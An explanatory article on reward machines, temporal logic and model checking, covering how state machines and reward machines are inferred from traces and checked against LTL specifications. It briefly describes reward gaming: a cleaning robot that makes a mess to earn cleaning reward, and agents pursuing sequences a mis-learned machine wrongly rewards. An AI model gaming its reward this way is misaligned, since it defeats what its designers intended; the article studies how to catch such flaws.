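# Learned reward machines checked against temporal-logic specifications

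## Reward machines, propositions and temporal logic

A reward machine is a finite automaton that rewards an artificial agent for what it does over time. At each step, the automaton reads which events from a fixed list have just happened, moves to a new internal state and outputs a numerical reward. The internal state tracks progress, so the automaton can reward a sequence such as "fetch coffee, then go to the office", whereas an ordinary reward function depends only on the present moment. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* to make agents learn faster. They argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

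Computer scientists have long checked finite automata exhaustively against requirements in temporal logic. Researchers have also found ways to infer reward machines from an agent's experience or from recordings of an expert. Together, the two techniques offer a way to find out what a learned reward function rewards before anyone relies on it. How much such a check proves depends on the machine's inputs and on what the requirement can refer to.

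### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a reward and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The usual model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. Here $S$ is a finite set of environment states, $A$ a finite set of actions, $r(s,a,s')$ the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability of that move. The agent follows a policy $\pi(a|s)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each environment state, and tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return

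$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ now, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner.

"Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend on the current move and not on how the agent got there. For rewards this is often false. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, gives the example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door again. The agent earns the reward only at the end, when the closed freezer looks much the same as it did at the start, unless the environment state records what came before. A programmer could add a flag to the environment state by hand for each thing worth remembering, but a reward machine does this systematically.

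### The coffee task

The standard example is OfficeWorld, a small grid on which the agent moves in the four compass directions. Some squares hold coffee, one holds mail and one is the office. Others hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them, and four are labelled A to D. The task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office without breaking a decoration. The environment state is the agent's current square, which doesn't show whether the agent has already reached a coffee square.

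A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about a moment, and the vocabulary $\mathcal{P}$ is the finite set of propositions. For OfficeWorld, the vocabulary is {coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C, D}. The labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ takes one move of the agent and returns its label, the set of propositions true at that moment. Stepping onto a coffee square gives {coffee}, and stepping onto a bare square gives the empty set. Eight propositions allow $2^8 = 256$ labels, but this map produces only nine of them. The proposition "coffee" means that the agent is standing on a coffee square. No proposition means that the agent is holding coffee, so the reward machine's state has to record that.

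Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define what they call a simple reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, with initial machine state $u_0$, and $F$ is a finite set of terminal ones, which end the episode.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It gives the next machine state from the current one and the label.
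- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function. It gives the payment for that step.

The coffee machine needs two ordinary machine states, $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and $u_1$ (coffee fetched), and two terminal ones, which for convenience can go by the names "done" and "broken". A decoration leads to "broken" from either, with reward 0. Coffee leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$, also with reward 0. From $u_1$ the office leads to "done" and pays 1. Every other label leaves the machine where it is. A trace, the sequence of labels from one run, then goes through like this:

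| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | { } | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | {office} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 3 | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | {mail} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 5 | {office} | $u_1 \to$ done | 1 |

The table omits other bare squares, which change nothing. The agent enters the same office at steps 2 and 5, but receives a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second. A reward function that depends only on the agent's square and move could not give these two different rewards.

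The reward becomes Markovian again once the agent keeps track of both things at once. Pair each environment state with each machine state, and let the pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ be the states of a new MDP, with transition probabilities

$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

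until the machine reaches a terminal state. This is a product: two models run in step on the same labels, with pairs of their states as its states. The pair ⟨office door, $u_0$⟩ differs from ⟨office door, $u_1$⟩, and the payment for stepping inside depends only on which of them the agent is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task with its machine attached, so ordinary learning algorithms apply unchanged. The price is size. A hundred squares and two ordinary machine states make two hundred pairs.

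In the general form of 2018 and 2020, a reward machine outputs a whole reward function over $(s,a,s')$ at each step, while in the simple form it outputs a number. The general form can express tasks whose rewards depend on quantities no label records, such as a small penalty for the force a simulated running robot applies to its joints, but a check on labels cannot cover those quantities. Below, "reward machine" means the simple form, whose definition has barely changed since then. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, and these machines still have a finite set of states, read sets of propositions, and attach the reward to the pair of machine states before and after the step.

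A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can only distinguish histories that a regular expression can distinguish. It can represent loops, branches and steps that can be done in either order, but it cannot base the reward on how many times a proposition has been true if that count has no upper limit.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to later moments. The central one is "until": $\varphi\, \mathcal{U}\, \psi$ is true now if $\psi$ is true now or at some later moment, and $\varphi$ is true at every moment before that. "Eventually", $\Diamond \varphi$, abbreviates $\text{true}\ \mathcal{U}\ \varphi$, and "always", $\Box \varphi$, abbreviates $\neg \Diamond \neg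 \varphi$. Three formulas about OfficeWorld, read aloud:

- $\Box \neg \text{decoration}$: "always, no decoration." The agent never steps on one.
- $\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\, \text{office})$: "eventually coffee, and from there eventually the office."
- $\neg \text{office}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{coffee}$: "no office until coffee." The agent stays out of the office until it reaches coffee, and it does reach coffee.

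A formula that someone requires a machine, a policy or a trace to satisfy is a specification.

The formula about decorations is a safety property, because once the agent has stepped on a decoration, nothing it does later can satisfy the formula. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define safety properties through bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can repair, and a specification is a safety property if every run that violates it has one. With a liveness property, every finite beginning can still be continued into a run that satisfies it. $\Diamond\, \text{office}$ is a liveness property, since an agent that has wandered for a thousand steps may still reach the office. The "until" formula combines both kinds. Entering the office too early violates it permanently. Wandering forever without reaching either the coffee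 or the office also violates it, but no finite beginning of such a run is a bad prefix. Without the requirement that the agent eventually reach the coffee, the formula would be a safety property.

This picture assumes infinite runs, over which LTL is usually interpreted. Many reinforcement learning tasks come in episodes that end, and this changes the meaning of some formulas, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On an infinite trace, $\Box \Diamond A$ means that the agent keeps returning to A forever, as on a patrol. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when the agent is on A at the last step, and so is $\Diamond \Box A$, "from some point on, always A". De Giacomo and Vardi also show that LTL on finite traces is strictly less expressive than finite automata. It cannot express that a trace has even length, while a two-state machine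 can give a reward on every second step. Some reward machines therefore have no equivalent LTL formula over the same vocabulary.

### Model checking

Model checking determines whether every run of a finite model satisfies a formula. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* describes the standard method, which negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the original. The method then forms the product of this automaton with the model and searches the product for an accepting run. If there is none, every run of the model satisfies the specification, including runs that nobody thought to test. An accepting run is a counterexample that a person can read. The time needed grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula, which Vardi considers reasonable because specifications are usually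 short.

Checking a general LTL property requires a search for a cycle that a bad run could repeat forever. For safety properties, which are easier, Kupferman and Vardi only check whether the product can reach a bad state, and the counterexample is then a finite trace. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They avoid most of that growth by using an automaton that only has to recognise at least one bad prefix of each violating run.

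The reward machine for the coffee task is small enough to check by hand. Let the proposition "rewarded" be true whenever the machine outputs a positive reward. The specification $\Box(\text{rewarded} \to \neg \text{decoration})$ then requires that the machine never give a positive reward at a moment when a decoration breaks. Its negation is $\Diamond(\text{rewarded} \wedge \text{decoration})$, whose automaton needs two states, "nothing wrong so far" and "violation". Combined with the machine's four states, these give eight pairs to search. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew in 2018, the edge from $u_1$ to "done" requires only that "office" be true, so the search finds a violation in two steps, {coffee} and then {office, decoration}. In the 2020 version, the same edge requires "office and not decoration", and the search finds no violation.

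The 2018 machine's violation makes no difference in OfficeWorld, because no square is both the office and a decoration, so the map never produces the label that triggers it. A model checker will find the violation if the model is the machine alone, reading any label, but not if the model also includes the map. Its result applies only to the model being checked. Whether such a violation means the machine is wrong is a harder question when the machine is learned.

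### From formulas to machines

Designers can also write the reward itself in LTL. *About Time* (2025), which adds clocks to reward machines, describes temporal logics and finite-state machines as the most widely used ways to specify history-dependent rewards, and notes that most LTL methods translate the formula into a machine. Camacho and colleagues give a general construction in which the designer supplies pairs $(r_i : \varphi_i)$, each meaning that the agent receives reward $r_i$ at any step where the trace so far satisfies $\varphi_i$. Each formula becomes a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects finite traces. The reward machine is the product of these automata, so automata with 3, 4 and 5 states give a machine with at most 60 states. At each step, the machine's reward is the sum of the $r_i$ whose automata have just entered an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues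 prove that the machine and the formulas define the same reward.

Writing the formula takes care. For the coffee task, Camacho and colleagues need more than "avoid decorations" and "coffee, then office". They add a clause essentially requiring that, after getting coffee, the agent is in the office only at the final step. Without it, an agent that already had its coffee could collect the reward repeatedly.

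The construction works for the fragments of LTL that a finite automaton can decide on a finite trace. These are:

- safety formulas, where the automaton recognises bad prefixes and the designer can attach a penalty to them;
- co-safe formulas, the mirror image, where some finite prefix already guarantees success and can trigger the payment;
- LTL on finite traces;
- past-time LTL, whose operators refer to earlier moments ("yesterday", "since").

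In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. This approach does not cover full LTL on infinite traces, because no finite prefix determines whether the agent will keep returning to A forever. Rewards for such conditions exist, but they correspond less closely to the formula. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. It assigns a small reward $r$ at each visit to an accepting state and discounts by $1-r$ there and by $1-r^2$ elsewhere, so steps between visits discount later rewards only slightly. The construction is meant to guarantee a lower bound, not equivalence with the formula.

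These checks are possible because a reward machine has few states and a fixed list of labels, which lets a program visit every reachable combination and stop. An exhaustive search is impractical for a neural reward model, a network trained to score images or text. On a digital computer such a model is technically finite too, but a single 64 by 64 greyscale image can take about $10^{9864}$ values. The network also has no built-in propositions that a specification could be written in. Verification tools for neural networks exist, but they typically prove other properties, such as a bound on the output for inputs close to a given one.

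The labelling function reduces the reward machine's input to a small set of propositions. Somebody must choose those propositions, and detectors must report them correctly, which real sensors often fail to do. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the labels and lets transitions test the environment state directly, through conditions such as linear inequalities over real numbers. These conditions must still come from a logic in which a program can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

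## Checking state machines before rewards were learned, 2008–2018

Software engineers were inferring finite-state machines from recorded behaviour, and using temporal logic to correct them, ten years before the first paper on reward machines. They wanted the machines as documentation, because a summary of what a program can do helps with testing and verification. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov (2008), in *Inferring Finite-State Models with Temporal Constraints*, point out that developers rarely keep such a model up to date, if they write one at all. Engineers can instead reconstruct it from execution traces, which are logs of what the program did. Each entry is an event such as "load" or "save", so an execution trace resembles a reward machine's trace with exactly one proposition true at each step and no rewards.

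### Merging states

The most common method of reconstruction, according to *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces* (2020), is state merging. It starts from a machine that allows only the recorded traces, and generalises by treating different moments in them as the same situation. Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, explain it with a train controller, and a cut-down version of their train is enough to show the steps. Suppose the log holds two traces, in which "open" and "close" refer to the doors:

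- start, stop, open, close
- open, close, start

The algorithm first arranges the two traces in a prefix tree. The root represents the moment before any event, each event leads to a new node, and traces that begin the same way share nodes until they diverge. These two differ from the first event, so the tree has eight nodes: the root, four for the first trace and three for the second. The tree allows only the two traces and their beginnings.

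Next the algorithm merges nodes, such as the root and the node after "start, stop". The train is standing with its doors closed at both, so merging them is right. The merged node now has two arrows for "open", so to keep the machine deterministic the algorithm also merges the nodes they lead to, and then the nodes after "close". A merge never removes a trace, but it usually adds some. This one already lets the train start and stop forever, which happens in neither log. Merging the node after "open, close" into the root leaves three states: standing with closed doors, standing with open doors, and moving.

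The algorithm has no information about what the nodes mean, however, and nothing in the log prevents it from merging the root with the node after "start". The merged machine would allow "start, open", in which the doors open on a moving train. Blocking the merge requires a negative trace, one that the machine must not allow. Dupont and colleagues get negative traces from a user. Before accepting a merge, their program shows the user a trace that the merge would add, such as one in which the controller restarts the train after stopping it. The program asks whether the trace should be allowed and labels it positive or negative according to the answer.

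Walkinshaw and Bogdanov get them from a model checker. The user supplies LTL formulas, for instance that after a start the doors don't open before the next stop, and the program then works in a loop:

1. Build the prefix tree.
2. Merge nodes for as long as no negative trace becomes possible.
3. Check the resulting machine against the formulas.
4. If the model checker returns a counterexample, such as "start, open", add it to the negative traces and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

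The program also tests individual merges against the formulas along the way, which cuts down the search.

They argue that this reduces the number of traces needed. A log records only what a program did, so an algorithm working from a log alone needs a great many traces before the absence of "start, open" suggests that the program cannot produce that sequence. Dupont and colleagues note that in competitions for learning automata, a machine with a hundred states typically took several thousand example strings to learn, and those competitions mostly used alphabets of two symbols. One formula rules out "start, open", "start, stop, start, open" and every longer variant at once. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov conclude that a formula can often express what might otherwise take thousands of traces to identify. They support this with only preliminary results, but the reasoning seems sound.

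The check only blocks merges that violate a formula someone has written, though. In the train example, the rule about opening doors does not stop the algorithm from wrongly merging "standing with open doors" with "standing with closed doors". The resulting two-state machine passes the check but lets the train start with its doors open. A second formula, requiring that no start occur between an open and the next close, would prevent this. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov expected such gaps, and they encouraged users to add formulas as the machine takes shape. Statechum, a freely available framework for this kind of inference, accepts such constraints in LTL or as automata.

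### Finding the smallest machine

State merging is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest machine that fits the data. A smaller machine is easier to read and less likely to contain distinctions that appear in the log only by chance. In *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties*, Ulyantsev, Buzhinsky and Shalyto (2016) tried merging on 100 random machines with five states each, and it missed the smallest solution in 12 cases. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of positive and negative strings is NP-complete, even without temporal-logic formulas. They therefore use a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or shows that none exist.

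Their best method fixes the number of states $N$ and describes the unknown machine with three kinds of Boolean variable. The variable $x_{v,i}$ is true if node $v$ of the prefix tree corresponds to state $i$, $y_{i,j,e}$ is true if event $e$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$, and $z_{i,a,e}$ is true if the machine outputs action $a$ on event $e$ in state $i$. These machines output actions in response to events, much as a reward machine outputs rewards. Constraints require that each node corresponds to exactly one state, that each state has at most one transition per event, and that the transitions and actions agree with the tree. Any solution to these constraints is a machine that reproduces the traces.

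A model checker tests this machine against the LTL formulas. Counterexamples go into a second tree, the negative tree, with variables $\bar{x}_{v,i}$ of its own. If a counterexample is finite and ends at node $v$, the solver receives the extra constraint

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \neg \bar{x}_{v,i},$$

meaning that no state of the machine corresponds to the end of that trace, so the machine cannot follow it that far. A violation of a liveness property has no such end. It consists of a prefix and then a cycle that repeats forever, say from node $u$ round to node $v$, and here the constraint is

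$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{N} \neg (\bar{x}_{u,i} \wedge \bar{x}_{v,i}).$$

The machine may follow the cycle once, but must not end in the state where it began. A machine that returns to that state only after two rounds would satisfy this constraint, but the next call to the model checker would catch it. Constraining cycles in this way lets the method handle any LTL formula, whereas Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's loop handles only safety properties because its negative traces are finite. When the solver finds no solution, no machine with $N$ states meets the constraints, and the program tries $N+1$, so the first machine to pass is provably the smallest.

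Ulyantsev and colleagues ran this on six systems from earlier studies. They also wrote their own version of Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's merging loop. It cannot handle output actions, so they ran it only on the three systems whose machines have none.

| System | Traces | LTL formulas | States | Merging | SAT loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm clock | 38 | 11 | 3 | – | 0.7 s |
| Elevator doors | 9 | 13 | 5 | – | 2.2 s |
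| Cash machine | 37 | 30 | 9 | – | 19.0 s |
| Text editor | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 s | 1.3 s |
| JHotDraw (drawing software) | 27 | 10 | 7 | 0.8 s | 3.6 s |
| CVS client (version control) | 12 | 29 | 18 | 36.2 s | over 48 h |

For the CVS client in the last row, the solver found a machine in 35 seconds with $N$ set to 18. It spent the remaining time trying to prove that no smaller machine exists, and someone who only wants a good machine can skip that proof.

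They tested three other exact methods. The most elaborate puts the search for counterexamples inside the Boolean formula, so that the solver looks for a machine with no violating run up to a given length. It solved only the alarm clock and the text editor, and the text editor took four hours. Calling a separate model checker and feeding back one counterexample at a time worked far better.

On random machines with 3 to 12 states, and with a limit of five minutes for each value of $N$, the SAT loop solved all 500 cases that required an arrow for every event in every state. Without that requirement, it solved 43 of 50 at the largest size. About 60% of the random cases took at least five rounds, so the formulas often ruled out machines that fit the traces. But Ulyantsev and colleagues had removed many cases that the traces alone could settle, so the figure can't be taken as typical of ordinary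 programs.

Building machines from formulas alone, without a log, also works badly. Unbeast, a tool that does this, served as a comparison and received the formulas along with the traces rewritten as LTL. Its machines had a median of 103 states for targets with at most three.

### A controller and its surroundings

Industrial controllers add a complication because their actions change the sensor readings they respond to. In *Counterexample-guided inference of controller logic from execution traces and temporal formulas* (2018), Chivilikhin, Buzhinsky and colleagues adapted the SAT loop to this setting, replacing the SAT solver with a constraint solver. They tested it on a pick-and-place manipulator, in which pneumatic cylinders and a suction unit carry workpieces from three input sliders to an output slider. Such controllers can have 10 to 20 yes-or-no inputs, and treating every combination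 as a separate event would give up to $2^{20}$ events. Each transition in their machines instead tests a few inputs.

They recorded 39 traces from an existing controller in simulation and wrote eight LTL formulas. Three forbid contradictory commands, such as extending and retracting the same cylinder at once, and two keep a pair of cylinders from moving at the same time. Two are liveness properties, which require that a workpiece on slider 1 is eventually lifted and that a lifted workpiece eventually reaches the output. The last forbids movement when there is nothing to do.

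The model checker analyzed the controller together with a hand-built model of the manipulator. Without the manipulator model, the sensor inputs could take any values, and a property about what eventually happens to a workpiece would be meaningless. As with the OfficeWorld map, the result depends on that model being correct.

A formula could replace a missing trace, but the loop then took much longer. With trace sets that included a run in which the controller lifts a workpiece from slider 1 twice in a row, the loop finished in 92 to 858 seconds, after about 11 solver calls on average. With sets that showed only a single lift from slider 1, the loop still found machines that satisfied the formula requiring the controller to keep lifting, but it took 8 to 18 hours and between 461 and 649 calls. Counterexamples had to supply the information that one more trace would have provided.

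Chivilikhin and colleagues also considered the matching formulas for sliders 2 and 3, and found that the original controller violates them. If a new workpiece always appears on slider 1 as soon as the last one leaves, the other two sliders wait forever. They left those formulas out, which is reasonable when the aim is to reconstruct a controller that already works. It also means that they treated the existing program's behavior as correct where it conflicted with a formula.

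### Checking a hand-written reward function

In the same year, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues ran a reward function through a model checker in *MoVEMo*. Their machine is drawn by a designer rather than learned, and consists of one or more automata for each goal. Each automaton's current state determines a reward, which may be a constant or a formula over sensor readings. The program combines these rewards into the single number that the learning agent receives.

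The designer draws the automata in UPPAAL, a model checker for finite machines with clocks, and writes the requirements in timed computation tree logic (TCTL), a relative of LTL that can also refer to time and to alternative futures. Mallozzi and colleagues use only its operator AG, "on every path, at every moment", which for their properties amounts to "always" in LTL. Simple extra automata model the environment and can produce any sensor value within a set range. If a property fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample and the designer revises the reward. Once all the properties hold, a translator turns the automata into a runtime monitor, a Java program that runs beside the agent, watches events and issues the rewards. The translator maps the automata's conditions to conditions in the program and their clocks to timers, so if the translation is faithful, the agent receives the same rewards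 that UPPAAL checked.

They tried it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent had to learn to steer, accelerate and brake, with rewards for keeping to the middle of the road and for driving at 100 km/h on straights and slower before curves. It lost reward for damage, for getting stuck and for coming close to other cars. The model for the check had 6 automata with 21 states in total. One of the two properties they print requires a negative speed reward whenever the car is on a straight and more than 10 km/h too slow:

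$$\Box\big(\text{straight} \wedge (v_{\text{goal}} - v > 10) \to r_{\text{speed}} < 0\big).$$

The second property is meant to guarantee a positive total reward when an undamaged car drives along the centre of a straight road, within 10 km/h of the goal speed. The printed formula seems to contain a mistake. It requires the speed error to be below 10, but it also repeats the first property's condition that the car is more than 10 km/h too slow. If "speed error" means the absolute difference from the goal speed, these conditions can never both be true, so the formula would hold, and a model checker would pass it, whatever reward the machine gives.

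With this reward the agent needed 2.1 hours on average to complete 20 laps on an empty track, compared with 3.4 hours with an existing reward function that favours speed along the track and penalises drifting sideways or off-centre. The new reward also contains much more information about curves, damage and getting stuck, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of the check. A fair test would have compared the checked reward with its first draft. Mallozzi and colleagues report that the check helped them fix mistakes in the reward, but they don't describe the mistakes.

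UPPAAL cannot enumerate real-valued speeds and positions, so the model divides each signal into steps between a lower and an upper bound, and the check would miss a violation between two steps or outside the bounds. The model includes only the signals that the reward uses, without the physics that connects them. The check also covers only the rewards the machine gives, not what the agent will learn to do. With other cars on the track, the agent spent 37.2% of its time stuck under the new reward, compared with 29.7% under the old one, although the new reward penalises getting stuck.

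Unlike the software models, a reward machine influences behaviour when it is used to train an agent. If an inferred model of a text editor wrongly allows some odd sequence of events, the editor behaves as before, and an engineer can run it to check the model. If a reward machine wrongly rewards an odd sequence, an agent that maximises reward has a reason to produce it, and training amounts to a search for such sequences. An error about a rare sequence, which would hardly matter in a model of a program, can therefore determine most of what the agent does.

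Mallozzi and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that earns reward only when it cleans something up, and so may learn to make a mess first. The requirement "reward only for cleaning" holds at every step of that behaviour. To catch the problem, somebody has to think of a formula about the mess. Later researchers used the SAT encodings to infer reward machines and imposed temporal requirements on them, but they had no existing program from which to determine what the machines should have rewarded.

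## Learning reward machines from observed rewards, 2019–2025

In 2019 two research groups showed that a reinforcement learning agent can infer a reward machine from its own experience. The agent is not given the machine that determines the environment's rewards, but it has the vocabulary and the labelling function, so it observes a label and a reward at every step. It then searches for a machine that would produce the same rewards from the same labels.

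Both groups wanted agents to learn faster, and neither checked its machines against a specification. Once an agent has a machine, it can learn on pairs of environment state and machine state, where the reward is Markovian again. It can also learn from the same step several times, once for each machine state. For example, after stepping into the office without coffee, the agent can look up the reward it would have received with coffee and update its estimates for both cases. This helps only if the machine is correct, at least for the sequences the agent encounters.

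### The smallest machine that fits the traces

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent start from a guess and correct it whenever it fails:

1. The agent runs an episode, using the current hypothesis machine to choose its actions, and records the labels and rewards.
2. It compares the recorded rewards with those that the hypothesis gives for the same labels. If they agree, it keeps the hypothesis and goes on learning.
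3. If they differ, the trace is a counterexample. The agent stores it and computes the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the new machine.

If the machine did not have to be the smallest one, the agent could store each trace as a separate branch of a tree. That machine would fit every trace seen so far but predict nothing about new ones. Xu and colleagues find the smallest machine with a SAT solver, as Ulyantsev and colleagues did for software models. They start with $k = 1$ machine states and increase $k$ until a solution exists.

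The formula is also similar, with rewards in place of output actions. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the long version of a 2022 conference paper, write it out. It has three kinds of variable. The Boolean $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true if label $\ell$ leads from machine state $p$ to machine state $q$. The number $o_{p,\ell}$ is the reward for reading $\ell$ in $p$. The Boolean $x_{\lambda,p}$ is true if the machine is in $p$ after the label sequence $\lambda$. For exact rewards, the constraints are:

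- **Start.** Before any label, the machine is in $u_0$ and nowhere else: $x_{\langle\rangle,u_0}$ is true, and $x_{\langle\rangle,p}$ is false for every other $p$.
- **Determinism.** For every machine state $p$ and every label $\ell$, exactly one of the variables $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true.
- **Movement.** Wherever a stored trace continues from $\lambda$ with the label $\ell$, $(x_{\lambda,p} \wedge d_{p,\ell,q}) \to x_{\lambda\ell,q}$.
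- **Reward.** If the trace shows reward $r$ at that step, $x_{\lambda,p} \to (o_{p,\ell} = r)$.

The coffee task shows how the loop works. Suppose, to make it slightly harder, that breaking a decoration does not end the episode but cancels all later rewards. With bare squares left out, the agent collects these counterexamples one after another:

| Trace | Labels | Rewards | Machine states needed |
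| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | {coffee}, {office} | 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | {office} | 0 | 2 |
| C | {decoration}, {coffee}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| D | {decoration}, {office} | 0, 0 | 3 |

A machine with one state, which gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the office, fits trace A alone. The agent then walks straight to the office, receives no reward and stores trace B. Now $o_{u_0,\{\text{office}\}}$ would have to be both 1 and 0, so the formula for $k=1$ has no solution. With two machine states, the formula has a solution in which coffee leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and visiting the office gives a reward of 0 in $u_0$ and 1 in $u_1$.

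This machine fits the traces so far, but they don't determine what decorations do, so the solver has to choose. Suppose it chooses to have decorations leave the state unchanged, and the agent then breaks one on its way to the coffee. Trace C contradicts this hypothesis. Two states are still enough to fit all three traces, but in only one way. The machine must be in $u_0$ before the last step of trace C, because entering the office in $u_1$ gives a reward of 1. If the decoration had left the machine in $u_0$, the coffee would have taken it to $u_1$. So the decoration must lead from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and coffee must lead from $u_1$ back to $u_0$. The smallest machine that fits all three traces therefore rewards an agent for breaking a decoration and then walking into the office.

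An agent that acts on this hypothesis has a reason to try that. It earns no reward, and trace D rules out any machine with only two states, because the decoration would now have to leave the machine in $u_0$. With a third state for "something is broken", the formula has a solution again. The true machine is one solution, but not the only one. In another, fetching coffee after breaking a decoration repairs the damage, so getting a second coffee and then going to the office would earn the reward.

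When the machine wrongly includes a reward, the agent pursues it, and the loop corrects the machine after the environment fails to give that reward. This is a reasonable way to learn in a simulator, but it means that the agent learns that breaking decorations earns no reward by breaking them. If the machine instead omits a reward that the environment would give, the agent has no such incentive to seek it and has to find it through random exploration.

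Xu and colleagues prove that the loop eventually settles on a correct machine. The stored set of traces only grows, so the smallest machine that fits it never gets smaller. That machine also never gets larger than the true machine, because the true machine fits every trace. There are finitely many machines up to that size, and a refuted hypothesis never returns, so the hypothesis eventually stops changing. If the final hypothesis were wrong about a sequence that can occur, an agent that keeps exploring would eventually find a counterexample.

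The last step of the proof requires episodes long enough to contain the counterexample, which means at least $2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$ environment steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of machine states. For a map of 9 by 12 squares and a machine with three states, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps on a map of that size. The bound covers the worst case, and much shorter episodes may well be enough, but the theorem does not apply to them.

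It does not cover the experiments for a second reason. SAT solvers are too slow for large sets of traces, so Xu and colleagues used a form of state merging in their tests, which runs in polynomial time but may miss the smallest machine. They tested it in three simulated worlds:

- In a residential area, a car had to reach its goal while stopping for exactly one time step at intersections on ordinary roads and never on priority roads. The agent found the best policy within 100,000 steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stayed near zero for up to two million steps, even with an extra bit for each proposition recording whether it had been true. Such bits cannot show whether the car has stopped once or twice at the present intersection.
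- In OfficeWorld, with four tasks of two to four events in a fixed order, it took 150,000 steps. The comparison methods reached 60% of the best possible reward in 200,000.
- In a 21 by 21 grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with four tasks such as fetching wood and then using a toolshed, it took 400,000 steps. The comparison methods reached 50% in 600,000.

### Asking for the missing traces

Joint inference uses whatever traces it is given, whereas L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, chooses the traces it needs. L* assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, in the version for machines with outputs, the learner submits a sequence of inputs and the teacher returns the outputs. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample.

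L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of labels so far, and each column for a way of continuing it. For the same coffee task, part of the table looks like this, with the final reward in each cell:

| Labels so far | then {office} | then {coffee}, {office} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| {coffee} | 1 | 1 |
| {decoration} | 0 | 0 |
| {coffee}, {decoration} | 0 | 0 |
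| {decoration}, {coffee} | 0 | 0 |

Rows with the same entries count as the same machine state. With only the first column, "none" and "{decoration}" have identical rows, but adding coffee to each gives different rows, 1 and 0. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the second column to separate them. The table must also be closed, meaning that extending any row by one label leads to a row that already represents a machine state. The three different rows here are the three machine states that joint inference reached after trace D. But L* also had to query what happens when the agent breaks a decoration after fetching coffee, which none of the traces A to D shows.

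The number of membership queries L* needs grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, and it needs fewer equivalence queries than the machine has states. But an agent has no teacher. To answer a membership query, it must make the labels occur in the right order, even though its actions may fail.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turns each query into a small learning task. A query contains labels and guessed rewards, and the answer is yes or no. A temporary reward machine gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it produces the next label in the query, so that it learns to produce the whole sequence. If the agent has not produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records "no" and changes the entry if the sequence appears later. A "no" can therefore mean either that the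 guessed rewards were wrong or that the agent did not produce the sequence.

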